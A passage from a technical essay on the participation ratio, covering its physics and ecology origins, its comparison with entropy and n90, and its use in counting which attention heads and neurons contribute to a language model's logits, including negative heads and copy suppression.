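The term "participation ratio" comes from physics. In *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica*, Bell and Dean (1970) computed how atoms vibrate in silica glass. They found that the vibrations were generally less extended than the plane-wave-like ones in perfect crystals, and were usually most localised at high frequencies and near the edges of frequency bands. Later papers credit them with the participation ratio, including *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), which studies how varied language models' answers are.

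Glass physicists still use it. In *Boson peak in covalent network glasses* (2025) the participation ratio of a vibration of $N$ particles is

$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{1}{N} \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\vec e_i \cdot \vec e_i)^2 \right]^{-1} ,$$

where $\vec e_i$ is the displacement of particle $i$ and the squared displacements sum to one. This differs from the formula for contributions in two ways. The shares are squared displacements, and the factor $1/N$ turns the count into a fraction of the particles, which is 1 if all of them move equally and $1/N$ if only one moves. *Boson peak, elasticity, and glass transition temperature in polymer glasses* (2019) adds that a sinusoidal plane wave gives 2/3. The reason is that the square of a sine averages 1/2 and its fourth power averages 3/8, and $(1/2)^2/(3/8) = 2/3$. Multiplying by $N$ recovers the count. In *Dynamics of SiO2 glasses*, for example, the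 most localised vibrations had a participation ratio of 0.012, which corresponded to about 8 atoms.

Physicists apply the same idea to electrons, usually through the reciprocal, called the inverse participation ratio. A high value means the electron stays near a few atoms and can't carry a current, so the measure helps tell insulators from metals.

In 1949 Edward Simpson proposed the sum of squared shares as a measure of concentration in a population, with $p_i$ as the fraction of individuals that belong to species $i$. The sum is the probability that two individuals drawn at random belong to the same species. Similarly, if you draw two tiny pieces of a logit at random, the probability that both came from the same source is $1/\text{PR}$.

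Mark Hill showed in 1973 that the reciprocal of Simpson's index belongs to a family of effective numbers of species, now called Hill numbers:

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^q\Big)^{1/(1-q)} .$$

The sum runs over the species that are present. The order $q$ controls how much the rare species count. At order 0 all species count equally, and $D_0$ is the number of species. At order 2, $D_2$ is the participation ratio. As $q$ grows without limit, $D_q$ approaches $1/p_{\max}$, which depends only on the share of the most common species. At every order, the effective number of species doubles, as a count should, when a forest merges with another of the same size and the same shares but with entirely different species.

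In economics, the sum of squared market shares is the Herfindahl index, which regulators use to judge how concentrated an industry is. They usually compute it from percentages, so a monopoly scores 10,000, and an index of 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms.

Political scientists still most often define the effective number of parties as Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera did in 1979, as one over the sum of squared vote or seat shares. A parliament split 75 to 25 has 1.6 effective parties. Critics have proposed alternatives that give more weight to the largest party or to the small ones. If the two lists with a participation ratio of 2.99 were seat shares, the first parliament would need a coalition, while one party would have a majority in the second. A formula that Grigorii Golosov proposed in 2010 distinguishes them, giving 2.9 effective parties for the first and 2.2 for the second.

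### Comparison with entropy and n90

The Hill number of order 1 is the most common alternative to the participation ratio. The formula for $D_q$ breaks down at $q = 1$, but its limit there is the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

$$D_1 = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big) .$$

Entropy measures the uncertainty about which source a randomly drawn piece of the logit came from. Its exponential is the number of equally contributing sources that would give the same uncertainty.

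n90 is a different kind of count. Oskin ranks a model's components by their contributions to a logit and counts how many it takes, from the top down, to reach 90 percent of the total. He distinguishes three possible totals (the net sum, the sum of the positive contributions and the sum of the absolute values), which are all the same when no contribution is negative.

If one source contributes half of the logit and fifty others contribute 1 percent each, the squared shares sum to $0.25 + 50 \times 0.0001 = 0.255$, so the participation ratio is 3.9. The exponential of the entropy is 14.1. n90 is 41, because reaching 90 percent takes the large source and forty of the small ones.

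The first two numbers differ because the participation ratio is one over the arithmetic mean of the shares, while the exponential of the entropy is one over their geometric mean. Both means weight each source by its own share. In this list, half the weight falls on a share of 0.5 and half on shares of 0.01, so the arithmetic mean is 0.255 and the geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 0.071$. The geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so the exponential of the entropy is never smaller than the participation ratio. The two are equal only when all the nonzero shares are equal.

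Dividing the second half of the logit among more or fewer equal sources shows how differently the three measures treat small contributions.

| Sources sharing the second half | Participation ratio | Exponential of entropy | n90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 14.1 | 41 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 | 141.4 | 4,001 |

If one source supplies half of the total, the participation ratio can't exceed 4, however many sources supply the rest. The exponential of the entropy grows with the square root of the number of remaining sources, and n90 grows in proportion to that number.

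The participation ratio is the right measure for finding out whether a few large sources dominate a logit, but small sources have little effect on it. The exponential of the entropy is better for measuring how widely the whole logit is spread, including over small sources. The measure n90 is the number of sources needed to account for nine tenths of the logit.

n90 has its own blind spot, since it ignores how the total is divided within the top 90 percent. Ten sources of 10 percent each have an n90 of 9. A list with one source of 82 percent and eighteen of 1 percent also has an n90 of 9, although its participation ratio is 1.5 and the first list's is 10. Nor is n90 an effective number in the strict sense, because $k$ equal sources give about $0.9k$ instead of $k$. It also depends on the choice of 90 percent: with 50 percent as the bar, the list with one large source and fifty small ones would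 need only one source.

Real data can look much like that list. Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of 15 language models for 50 metaphors about time, and had another model label what each response compared time to. Some of the 750 responses offered several comparisons, so there were 1,229 labels, of which 604 (49 percent) were "river". The exponential of the entropy was 6.2, with the rarest comparisons pooled into one group. The participation ratio, calculated from the same published counts, is 3.6. The nine most common comparisons make up 90 percent of the labels.

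Schaeffer and colleagues tested an earlier claim that such responses form two clusters. Of the 617 responses that used a single metaphor, 85.1 percent used the river, and no other metaphor was common. The exponential of the entropy was still 1.86, close to the two that the claim predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that an effective number near two can come from two equal groups or from one dominant group and many rare ones, so they read it alongside the top share. The participation ratio would have been less misleading here, because a top share of 0.851 limits it to at most $1/0.851^2$, or about 1.4.

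None of the three is the number of sources a system needs to work. Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, computed the participation ratio of the vector that specifies what an image generator should draw, using the absolute value of each entry as its contribution. For a model called REPA, the result was 17.7 out of 1,152 entries. Setting the 448 smallest entries to zero barely changed a standard image-quality score, which was 7.2 for the unaltered model (lower is better). Zeroing 762 entries raised the score to 9.2. Zeroing 1,110 raised it to 56 and ruined the images, even though the 42 remaining entries were more than twice the participation ratio.

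### Other quantities called the participation ratio

Pham and colleagues use the formula defined here for a list of sizes. Other papers use "participation ratio" for different quantities, and their values aren't comparable without conversion. The table gives each formula's result for the list with one source of 50 percent and fifty of 1 percent.

| Formula | Value for this list | Value for $k$ equal sources |
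|---|---|---|
| $(\sum c_i)^2 / \sum c_i^2$ | 3.92 | $k$ |
| the same, divided by $n$ | 0.077 | $k/n$ |
| $\sum c_i \,/ \sqrt{\sum c_i^2}$ | 1.98 | $\sqrt{k}$ |
| exponential of the entropy | 14.14 | $k$ |
| $(\sum c_i^2)^2 / \sum c_i^4$ | 1.04 | $k$ |

Three of the five give $k$ for $k$ equal sources, so testing an unfamiliar implementation on equal contributions can't show which of those three it computes. Testing it on unequal contributions is safer.

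The square-root version of the participation ratio is the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) divided by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). For $n$ values, it runs from 1 to $\sqrt{n}$. In *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris (2026) take this definition from earlier work and apply it to determinants that describe how groups of hidden neurons in a small network respond jointly to changes in the input. For one input to a network with 4,960 such determinants, the ratio fell from 50.8 before training to 7.4 afterwards. Squaring these values gives effective numbers of about 2,577 and 55 determinants.

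Means don't convert this way, because the mean of the squares is larger than the square of the mean. Fernández and colleagues report a mean of 4.94 and a standard deviation of 1.70 over all the test inputs of the trained networks. The square of the mean is 24.4, but the mean of the squared values is 27.3.

Fernández and colleagues object to the measure because its maximum depends on the size of the network. Two equal nonzero entries give the same value in a list of two as in a list of sixteen, although the magnitude is spread evenly across the first list and concentrated in an eighth of the second. In terms of the squared version, their proposed score is $1 - \ln \text{PR} / \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of entries. It is 0 for the first list and 0.75 for the second. Dividing the participation ratio by $n$, as physicists do and as Pham and colleagues do in part of their analysis, is a simpler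 correction. These corrections make sense for measuring evenness, but a count of sources should be two for both lists, because the other fourteen entries in the second contribute nothing.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) uses the name "participation ratio" for the exponential of the entropy. Xu records one attention head's outputs over a batch of texts as a matrix, finds its singular values (which measure how strongly the outputs extend in each direction), and computes the exponential of the entropy of their squares. For shares like those in the table, Xu's formula gives 14 and the usual formula gives 4.

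The version of the participation ratio that uses squared amplitudes comes from the physics of vibrations and electrons. Squaring is natural there because the squares add up to a fixed total. For example, the squared entries of an electron's wave function are probabilities and sum to one. A logit is the sum of the contributions themselves, so their shares don't need squaring. In the table, squaring reduces the participation ratio from 3.92 to 1.04 because it makes the largest source even more dominant.

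Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, uses the reciprocal of the squared version, multiplied by $L$, to study how attention scores vary over the positions of a text. For a unit vector $v$ with $L$ entries, $L \sum_j v_j^4$ is 1 if the entries are all the same size, $L$ if only one is nonzero, and about 3 if they are normally distributed. Lee found values between 2.85 and 3.63 in 16 language models, so the effective number of positions was roughly $L/3$. For normally distributed entries, using absolute values instead of squares would give an effective number of $0.64L$.

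The most common use of the name in machine learning and neuroscience is for a measure of dimension. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, record a network's hidden activations on many inputs and compute their covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the variances along perpendicular directions, and the participation ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} .$$

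This is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. Ratzon and Barak also use the name for weight matrices. They mostly replace the eigenvalues with squared singular values, but the derivation in their main text uses unsquared ones because that gives the simplest expression. For a matrix with singular values 3 and 1, the squared version gives 1.22 and the unsquared version gives 1.6.

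*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) applies the eigenvalue formula to a correlation matrix of 15 survey answers, to compare human respondents with ones simulated by language models. For such a matrix the formula reduces to $15/(1 + 14\,\overline{r^2})$, where $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation over pairs of different answers. The result is 15 if the answers are uncorrelated and 1 if they are all perfectly correlated.

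The number of sources can be large when the dimension is small, and vice versa. Suppose ten sources always contribute equally to the logit, but the logit varies from text to text. The participation ratio of the contributions is 10 on every text. Their covariance matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, because the ten contributions rise and fall together, so its participation ratio is 1. Now suppose the logit is the same on every text and a single source supplies all of it, with each of the ten sources doing so equally often. The participation ratio of the contributions is 1 on every text, but the covariance matrix has nine equal nonzero eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 9.

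## What to do with contributions that push against the winner

The proof that the participation ratio lies between 1 and the number of sources assumes that no contribution is negative, but real lists nearly always contain negative contributions. In the two-layer example, MLP 1 lowers the winner's logit by 0.8, and both MLP 1 and the embedding lower the margin. How a researcher treats these sources can change the count by a factor of several hundred.

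### Three conventions

The simplest convention is to ignore the signs and use absolute values, so that a source counts by the size of its contribution whichever way it pushes. Another is to leave out the negative contributions and count only the sources that support the winner. A researcher can also keep the signs, which gives the signed ratio:

$$\text{signed ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2} .$$

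Negative contributions now subtract from the sum in the numerator, while their squares still add to the denominator.

In the example, the contributions to the winner's logit are 0.4, 0.8, −0.8, 2.4 and 1.2, and the contributions to the margin are −0.4, 0.4, −1.2, 1.2 and 0.8.

| Convention | Winner's logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 5.6² / 8.64 = 3.63 | 4.0² / 3.84 = 4.17 |
| Positive contributions only | 4.8² / 8.00 = 2.88 | 2.4² / 2.24 = 2.57 |
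| Signs kept | 4.0² / 8.64 = 1.85 | 0.8² / 3.84 = 0.17 |

Only one of the five contributions to the winner's logit is negative, and the signed and absolute ratios differ by a factor of about two. In the margin, the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so the signed ratio is 25 times smaller than the absolute ratio.

The absolute ratio measures how many sources contribute a sizeable amount for or against the target. The positives-only ratio counts only the sources that favour the target and ignores the size of the contributions against it. For a margin, you can also compute the positives-only ratio for the sources that favour the rival. In the example there are two of these, with a ratio of 1.6, so it is worth giving the ratio for each side.

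Leaving out the negative contributions usually lowers the count, but it can also raise it. If ten sources contribute 1 each and an eleventh contributes −10, the participation ratio is 10 for the positive contributions alone but only 3.6 for the absolute values of all eleven, because the −10 is so much larger than the rest.

### Why the signed ratio is not a count

A count of sources cannot be 0.17. The formula fails here because the earlier proof requires every share to lie between 0 and 1, and the five sources supply −50, 50, −150, 150 and 100 percent of the margin. These shares still add up to 100 percent, but their squares sum to 6, so the ratio is 1/6.

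A signed ratio above one isn't a count of sources either. Suppose $k$ sources contribute 1 each and $m$ sources contribute −1 each. The signed ratio is then $(k-m)^2/(k+m)$. With 60 sources for and 40 against, it is 4. With 55 for and 45 against, it is 1, the same as for a single source that supplies the whole logit. In both cases all 100 contributions have the same magnitude, so no set of four sources, or single source, stands out from the rest.

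The trouble is that the signed ratio mixes two separate properties: how evenly the contributions are spread, and how far they cancel. Write $N$ for the net sum, $A$ for the sum of the absolute values and $Q$ for the sum of the squares. The cancellation ratio $|N|/A$ is 1 if every contribution pushes the same way and 0 if they cancel completely. Multiplying and dividing the signed ratio by $A^2$ gives

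$$\frac{N^2}{Q} = \frac{A^2}{Q} \times \left(\frac{|N|}{A}\right)^2 ,$$

so the signed ratio equals the absolute ratio times the square of the cancellation ratio. Since $|N|$ never exceeds $A$, the signed ratio never exceeds the absolute ratio, and the two are equal only when no contribution opposes another.

For the winner's logit, the cancellation ratio is 4.0/5.6, or 0.71. Its square is 0.51, and 3.63 × 0.51 = 1.85. For the margin, the ratio is 0.8/4.0, or 0.2. Its square is 0.04, and 4.17 × 0.04 = 0.17.

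Reporting the absolute ratio and the cancellation ratio separately is clearer than combining them into a signed ratio. A signed ratio near 2 could come from two equal contributions toward the winner and none against it, or from hundreds of contributions that almost cancel. The separate ratios distinguish these cases, and readers can still compute the signed ratio from them.

### What pure noise gives

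Suppose the $n$ contributions are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Their average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so for a long list $A$ is close to $n\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $Q$ is close to $n\sigma^2$. This gives the $0.64\,n$ mentioned earlier:

$$\frac{A^2}{Q} \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\, n \approx 0.64\,n .$$

That is about 16 for a list of 25 sources and about 29,300 for the 46,080 neurons and channels in Oskin's model. Yet none of these sources systematically supports the logit. A large absolute ratio alone is therefore not evidence that many sources support a prediction.

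If the contributions are noise with random signs, the signed ratio $N^2/Q$ averages exactly 1, however long the list is and whatever sizes the contributions have. Expanding $N^2$ gives $Q$ plus the products of all pairs of different contributions. Each product is as likely to be negative as positive, so the products average to zero. Individual lists scatter widely around this mean. If no source dominates, the signed ratio behaves like the square of a standard normal variable, which is below 1 about 68 percent of the time and above 4 about 5 percent of the time.

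The signed ratio is therefore useful for comparing the actual net sum with the one random signs would leave. If a long list has a signed ratio of 100, its net sum is ten times as large as random signs typically produce, which suggests that many sources push the same way.

The winning logit needs a stricter baseline because it is the highest of many. If the contributions to the logits of all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary were independent noise, the highest logit would lie about 4.2 standard deviations above zero by chance, and its signed ratio would be about 18. In a real model the logits of related tokens are correlated, which weakens this selection effect, but a signed ratio of 10 for a winning logit would still be weak evidence that the contributions differ from noise.

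### Three totals for n90

n90 requires the same choice, because the "90 percent" can refer to different totals. Oskin compared them on the 12-layer model he trained, using 115 predictions in which the model gave its top token a probability of at least 0.3. The median number of components needed to reach 90 percent was 53 for the net sum, 11,974 for the sum of positive contributions, and 23,971 for the sum of absolute values, which is about half of all the components. These are counts of top-ranked components rather than participation ratios, so the $0.64n$ baseline doesn't apply to them.

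The totals differ so much because most of the contributions cancel. For the median prediction, the negative contributions added up to about 20 times the net sum, so the positive ones must add up to about 21 times that sum, and the cancellation ratio is about 1/41. By the identity above, the signed ratio is then about 1,700 times smaller than the absolute ratio.

The net count is the number of components it takes to pass 90 percent of the net, adding them from the most positive to the most negative. The running total passes that mark after 53 components, climbs to 21 times the net, and then falls back as the negative contributions are added. The margin in the five-source example follows the same pattern, with running totals of 1.2, 2.0, 2.4, 2.0 and 0.8. Attention 2 alone takes it past 90 percent of 0.8, so n90 is 1 for the net, compared with 3 for the positive total and 4 for the absolute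 total.

Oskin regards the net as the right total because it is what the components add to the output. He considers the rest a side effect of how the model carries information between layers and keeps it organised. He also tested the choice by removing components. Removing the 16 with the most positive contributions lowered the winner's logit by 5.1 times the average change in other tokens' logits. Removing the 16 with the largest contributions in absolute value lowered it by 2.9 times that average, because that ranking includes components that push strongly against the winner, and removing those can raise its logit.

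The net count is hard to interpret as the number of components that carry the prediction, because addition doesn't specify which positive contribution cancels which negative one. In the example, the net count picks out attention 2, with 1.2. But MLP 1's −1.2 could just as well cancel attention 2 exactly, and the embedding's −0.4 could cancel attention 1's 0.4, leaving MLP 2 with the whole margin of 0.8. Both readings give the same total, and the list of contributions gives no reason to prefer either.

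The gap between the net and absolute totals also proves little, because noise alone can produce a large one. In the noise model above, each of the 50,257 logits is the sum of 46,080 contributions. In units of $\sigma$, the highest logit has a net sum of about 4.2 × √46,080, or roughly 910, and an absolute total of about 36,800. Its negative contributions add up to about 17,900 in magnitude, or 20 times the net sum.

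| | Oskin's model (median) | Highest logit in pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| Components for 90% of the net | 53 | about 290 |
| Components for 90% of the positives | 11,974 | about 14,900 |
| Components for 90% of the absolute total | 23,971 | about 29,800 |
| Opposing mass divided by the net | about 20 | about 20 |

Noise reproduces the amount of cancellation and a gap of two orders of magnitude between the net and absolute counts. The real contributions are more concentrated at the top, with 53 components where the noise has 290, but noise drawn from a distribution with heavier tails than the normal would also lower that number. A small net count is therefore no better evidence of a small circuit (a set of parts that together carry out one task) than a large absolute count is of a large one. Oskin's stronger evidence comes from experiments that remove components or keep only a few of them.

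### The case that the opposition is not a circuit

The large opposing total could still be a separate mechanism that suppresses unwanted tokens. If so, the suppression should be stronger for a plausible token that the earlier text counts against than for other tokens. Oskin tested this on a hundred pairs of positions per model. The two positions in a pair share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions, X and Y, because the earlier text differs. At the position where the model predicts Y, X is a token that could easily have followed the same last four tokens.

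Oskin measured every component's contribution to X at the position where X lost, and compared the negative contributions with three baselines: contributions to another token from the model's top fifty (the competitor), contributions to a random token from the vocabulary, and X's own contributions with their signs shuffled. The shuffled baseline is needed because, among tens of thousands of contributions, the components with the most negative ones will look like strong suppressors even if the signs are random.

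| Model | Opposing ÷ supporting total: X / competitor | Share of components for 90% of the opposition: actual / shuffled | Rise in logit after removing 8 top opponents: X / competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's own model | 0.96 / 0.97 | 26% / 26% | 0.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.86 / 0.88 | 24% / 23% | 1.6 / 1.8 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.86 / 0.87 | 16% / 16% | 2.3 / 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.91 / 0.92 | 20% / 20% | 1.3 / 1.4 |

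The negative contributions to the losing token, X, were no larger in total than those to the winner, and they were spread across components as thinly as they would be if the signs were random. The components' net contribution to X was positive on at least 95 percent of pairs. X lost because the positive contributions to the winner were larger, by a median of three to five logits.

Much of the contribution against the winner doesn't depend on the text. Oskin split each component's activation into its average over positions and the deviation from that average. The average part supplied about three quarters of both the positive and the negative total in his own model, about half in GPT-2, and about a quarter in Gemma-3 and Qwen. This part is constant, so it can't reflect how well a token fits a particular sentence. Removing it left the comparison with the baselines essentially unchanged.

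This is good evidence about most of the opposing mass. Oskin concludes more broadly that "not this" circuits "are not there", but several earlier and later findings seem to contradict that.

### Heads that write against the answer

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave an early report of negative heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small predicts the recipient's name in sentences where, for example, John gives something to Mary. The right name gets a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 percent of cases, and the average margin is 3.56 nats. To find the heads that write directly to the answer, they replaced each head's direct input to the logits with what the same head wrote on a sentence with three unrelated names. This lowered the margin sharply for three heads but raised it for heads 10.7 and 11.10 (head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11, counting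 from zero).

The three helpful heads, the name movers, attend to a name and raise its logit. The other two also attend to names but lower their logits, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. They checked this in the weights by computing what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. When they reversed the sign of the negative heads' output, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in 98 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for an average head. They speculated that the negative heads may keep the model from being too confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

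In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found a more general explanation by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a repeat of "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues disabled everything else in the head, and this behaviour alone reproduced 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Across the training text, the head lowers the model's average error. It lowers the right answer's logit in the sentences about John and Mary only because the right answer there is a copied word.

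Whether such a head counts as an opponent depends on the target. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, the negative heads lower the winner's logit. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes heads in models of 160 million to 1 billion parameters that attend to the second mention of the repeated name and lower that name's logit. The repeated name, "John" in the example, is the rival, so these heads contribute negatively to its logit and positively to the margin. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) likewise suggests that a negative head in GPT-2 Medium may demote the wrong name directly.

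The sign of a head's contribution can also change. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, deleted 30 percent of GPT-2's MLP neurons and left every attention head in place. Accuracy on the name task fell from 94.8 to 17.7 percent. The name movers still copied names, but they now attended mostly to the wrong one. Their total contribution to the margin became negative and shrank to about 31 percent of its original size. The negative name movers changed sign as well. A count based on absolute values would reflect the name movers' smaller contributions but not their shift toward the wrong answer.

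Gao and Gao found opposition on a larger scale in Qwen3-4B, on the prompts that list sentences with invented labels. They identified 24 attention heads in layers 22 to 34 that write against the label the model has seen most recently, and called them brakes. When they replaced the outputs of all 24 with their averages over the prompts, the margin rose by 1.39 nats, from an average of 0.68. Doing the same to 24 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.22. They chose the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another, so the result isn't an artefact of picking the most negative values from many heads.

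The brakes correct a bias toward recent examples. The heads that look up the right label attend more to these than to early ones, and without the brakes the model tends to answer with whichever label came last. Each brake is weak on its own, and the largest changes the margin by only 0.13 nats. In Llama-3.2-3B, no single head changes the margin by more than 0.12 nats, but replacing the 24 top-ranked brakes together raises it by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

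Gao and Gao also looked for brakes in four Qwen3 models, this time using real words such as "animal" and "food" as labels and sometimes attaching them to the wrong examples. A model can then follow either the examples or the meaning of the word. The heads that suppress the word's meaning had a summed effect of 1.7 nats in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 2.1 at 1.7 billion, 3.6 at 4 billion and 4.0 at 8 billion. The larger models also followed the examples better when the labels were swapped. It remains unclear what makes the brakes develop. Contrary to Gao and Gao's prediction, fine-tuning on prompts with many examples did not strengthen them.

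*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) finds smaller effects of the same kind in function-vector heads, which carry a description of the task that a prompt demonstrates. It divides these heads into writers, which support the answer, and cancellers, whose average contribution is negative. The strongest canceller in each setting contributed between −0.14 and −0.22 nats. In 20 of 27 cases, the negative contribution came mainly from the examples and the query, which is hard to explain as constant background.

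Prompts with an explicit "not" come closest to the circuits Oskin looked for. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies a head in Gemma 3 12B that makes the original answer less likely when a question contains a negation. Resetting the part of the head's output that came from the answer tokens to the value it has without the negation raised the original answer's log-probability by 0.129 nats. But *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that attention layers suppress the original answer less often than they promote the new one, which fits Oskin's view that tokens win mainly through stronger support.

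Another candidate is the "negative circuit" that *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports in models that count the letters in a word. The final MLP lowers the probability of the correct count by about 7.5 percentage points. This figure comes from the logit lens, so it includes both the MLP's direct contribution against the answer and the effect of its output on the final norm's scale.

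### Whether the findings conflict

Most of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Oskin asked whether a losing token meets more opposition than other plausible tokens do. Copy suppression applies to any token that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text, including the eventual winner and the competitor in Oskin's baseline. A head that suppresses all copied words alike would raise the opposition equally on both sides of his comparison, so the comparison would show no difference.

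A single opposing head can also be too small to noticeably change the ratio of opposition to support. The median winning logit in Oskin's model is 12.3, so opposition at 20 times the net is roughly 250 logits, and a head that lowered a token's logit by 2 would change the ratio by less than 0.01. Oskin's removal test is more sensitive to individual opponents, but it removes eight neurons or channels at a time. An attention head in this model has 64 channels, so if its negative write is spread over all of them, removing eight leaves most of it in place. Gao and Gao removed whole heads and still saw large effects only when they removed many at once.

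The texts also differ. Oskin used ordinary passages with confident predictions. In the name sentences and the labelled examples, the answer is a word from the prompt and the main risk is copying the wrong one, so heads that restrain copying have more copying to restrain than usual. Even on ordinary text, half of head 10.7's benefit comes from the 5 percent of predictions where it helps most.

Oskin is probably right that most of the opposing mass is background, and that including it in the explanation inflates the count. His broader claim, that models contain no circuits for rejecting a token, goes further than his test supports. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the models he tested, is a counterexample, although it rejects repeated words in general, not one particular competing token. Applying the shuffled-sign baseline to whole heads, on text where a copied word is a strong candidate, would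 test the claim more directly.

Deleting the negative contributions and pooling them all are both unsatisfactory when counting sources. McDougall and colleagues warn that methods which look only for supporting components will miss negative heads and misdescribe how the model works. Pooling hides a few meaningful negative contributions among thousands of background terms. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a study of compressed models, takes a more careful approach. It sums the contributions of the known copy-suppression heads separately, as "standing suppression", and expresses the total as a percentage of the margin. The remaining heads and MLPs form their own group.

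## How the choice of sources and target changes the count

Pooling several heads into one source changes the list of contributions and usually the participation ratio, even though the model and its prediction stay the same. The ratio also depends on the target and on how a researcher combines results from different prompts.

### Splitting and merging sources

Suppose we split every source into $m$ equal parts. The total stays the same, but each squared contribution $c^2$ becomes $m \times (c/m)^2 = c^2/m$. The sum of squares is therefore divided by $m$, and the ratio is multiplied by $m$. For example, splitting every source into 64 equal parts raises a ratio of 4 to 256.

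Real sources divide unevenly. If no part is negative, let $R_i$ be the participation ratio of the parts of source $i$ taken on their own. Each squared share $p_i^2$ then becomes $p_i^2/R_i$, so

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{split}}} = \sum_i \frac{p_i^2}{R_i} .$$

Two equal sources have a participation ratio of 2. Splitting each into 64 equal parts raises it to 128, but splitting only one raises it to 3.94, because the other still supplies half of the total as a single source.

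A ranking that mixes large and small units can favour the large ones. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ranked attention heads and whole MLP layers together by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10 percent for each prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP layers made up about 4 percent of the list but up to 41 percent of the sources kept. In the two Gemma 2 models, they made up 93.5 and 98.5 percent of the sources kept by one of the two ranking methods. The comparison favours MLPs because each MLP entry pools thousands of neurons, while each attention layer is split into several heads, though MLPs may well also matter more than heads in these models.

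When contributions have mixed signs, merging sources also hides cancellation. In the five-source example, the first layer's attention adds 0.8 to the winner's logit and its MLP subtracts 0.8. Merging by layer leaves contributions of 0.4, 0 and 3.6, and the absolute ratio falls from 3.63 to $4.0^2/13.12 = 1.22$. The cancellation ratio rises from 0.71 to 1, the value it would have if no source had lowered the winner's logit. Merging by type (embedding, attention, MLPs) gives contributions of 0.4, 3.2 and 0.4, and an absolute ratio of 1.52.

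Merging sources can even raise the absolute ratio. If nine sources contribute 1 each, a tenth contributes 100 and an eleventh contributes −99, the ratio is 2.2. Merging the last two gives a single contribution of 1, so there are now ten equal contributions and the ratio is 10.

Oskin measured how the choice of unit changes n90 in his 12-layer model, using the net total. Counting attention by channel gave the median of 53 components mentioned earlier, with attention's share at 27 percent. Counting it by head gave 24 components and a share of 45 percent. The full list shrank by only a fifth, from 46,080 components to 37,008, because the MLP neurons were still counted separately. The drop in n90 was much larger, probably because a head can rank near the top when its channels' small contributions are added together.

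Channels are less well defined than neurons, although Oskin treats them as counterparts. A neuron has its own nonlinear function, which fixes what counts as one neuron. A head has no such function between its value vectors and its output matrix, so we can multiply the value weights by any invertible matrix and the head's output block by the inverse, which changes the channels but not what the head writes. For any head with a nonzero contribution to a logit, some choice of matrix puts the whole contribution on one channel, and another spreads it equally over all 64. The participation ratio within the head can therefore be anything from 1 to 64 in models that compute the same function. A count by head avoids this problem because each head's total contribution stays the same.

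### The embedding and the biases

Adding one more source to a list has a lopsided effect. Let the list have absolute total $A$ and sum of squares $Q$, and let the new source have size $b$. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{(A+b)^2}{Q+b^2} ,$$

which is largest at $b = Q/A$, where it is exactly one more than the old ratio. So an extra source can raise the count by at most 1. A large one can lower it almost to 1. If a hundred sources contribute 1 each, the ratio is 100, and adding a constant of 30 cuts it to 16.9.

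In the example, leaving out the embedding lowers the absolute ratio from 3.63 to 3.19 for the winner's logit and from 4.17 to 3.52 for the margin. The remaining contributions to the margin sum to 1.2 instead of the model's actual margin of 0.8, so a measure based on the net total no longer describes that margin.

Gao and Gao include the embedding, but Oskin leaves it out, as do Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) in their sum for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*. The embedding's contribution isn't always negligible. When Oskin set every neuron and attention channel at the predicting position to zero, the embedding alone still produced the same top token in 12 percent of 150 predictions.

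Omitting the embedding can also distort the opposing total. Oskin finds that the bottom two layers of his model erase the input token from the residual stream. If the list excludes the embedding but includes those layers' writes, the writes that cancel the embedding look like opposition to the target.

We also have to decide whether to keep GPT-2's layer biases within their layers, list them separately or pool them, because each choice gives a different participation ratio. The constant from the final norm's bias doesn't belong to any source, so it's best left out of the ratio.

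### The target

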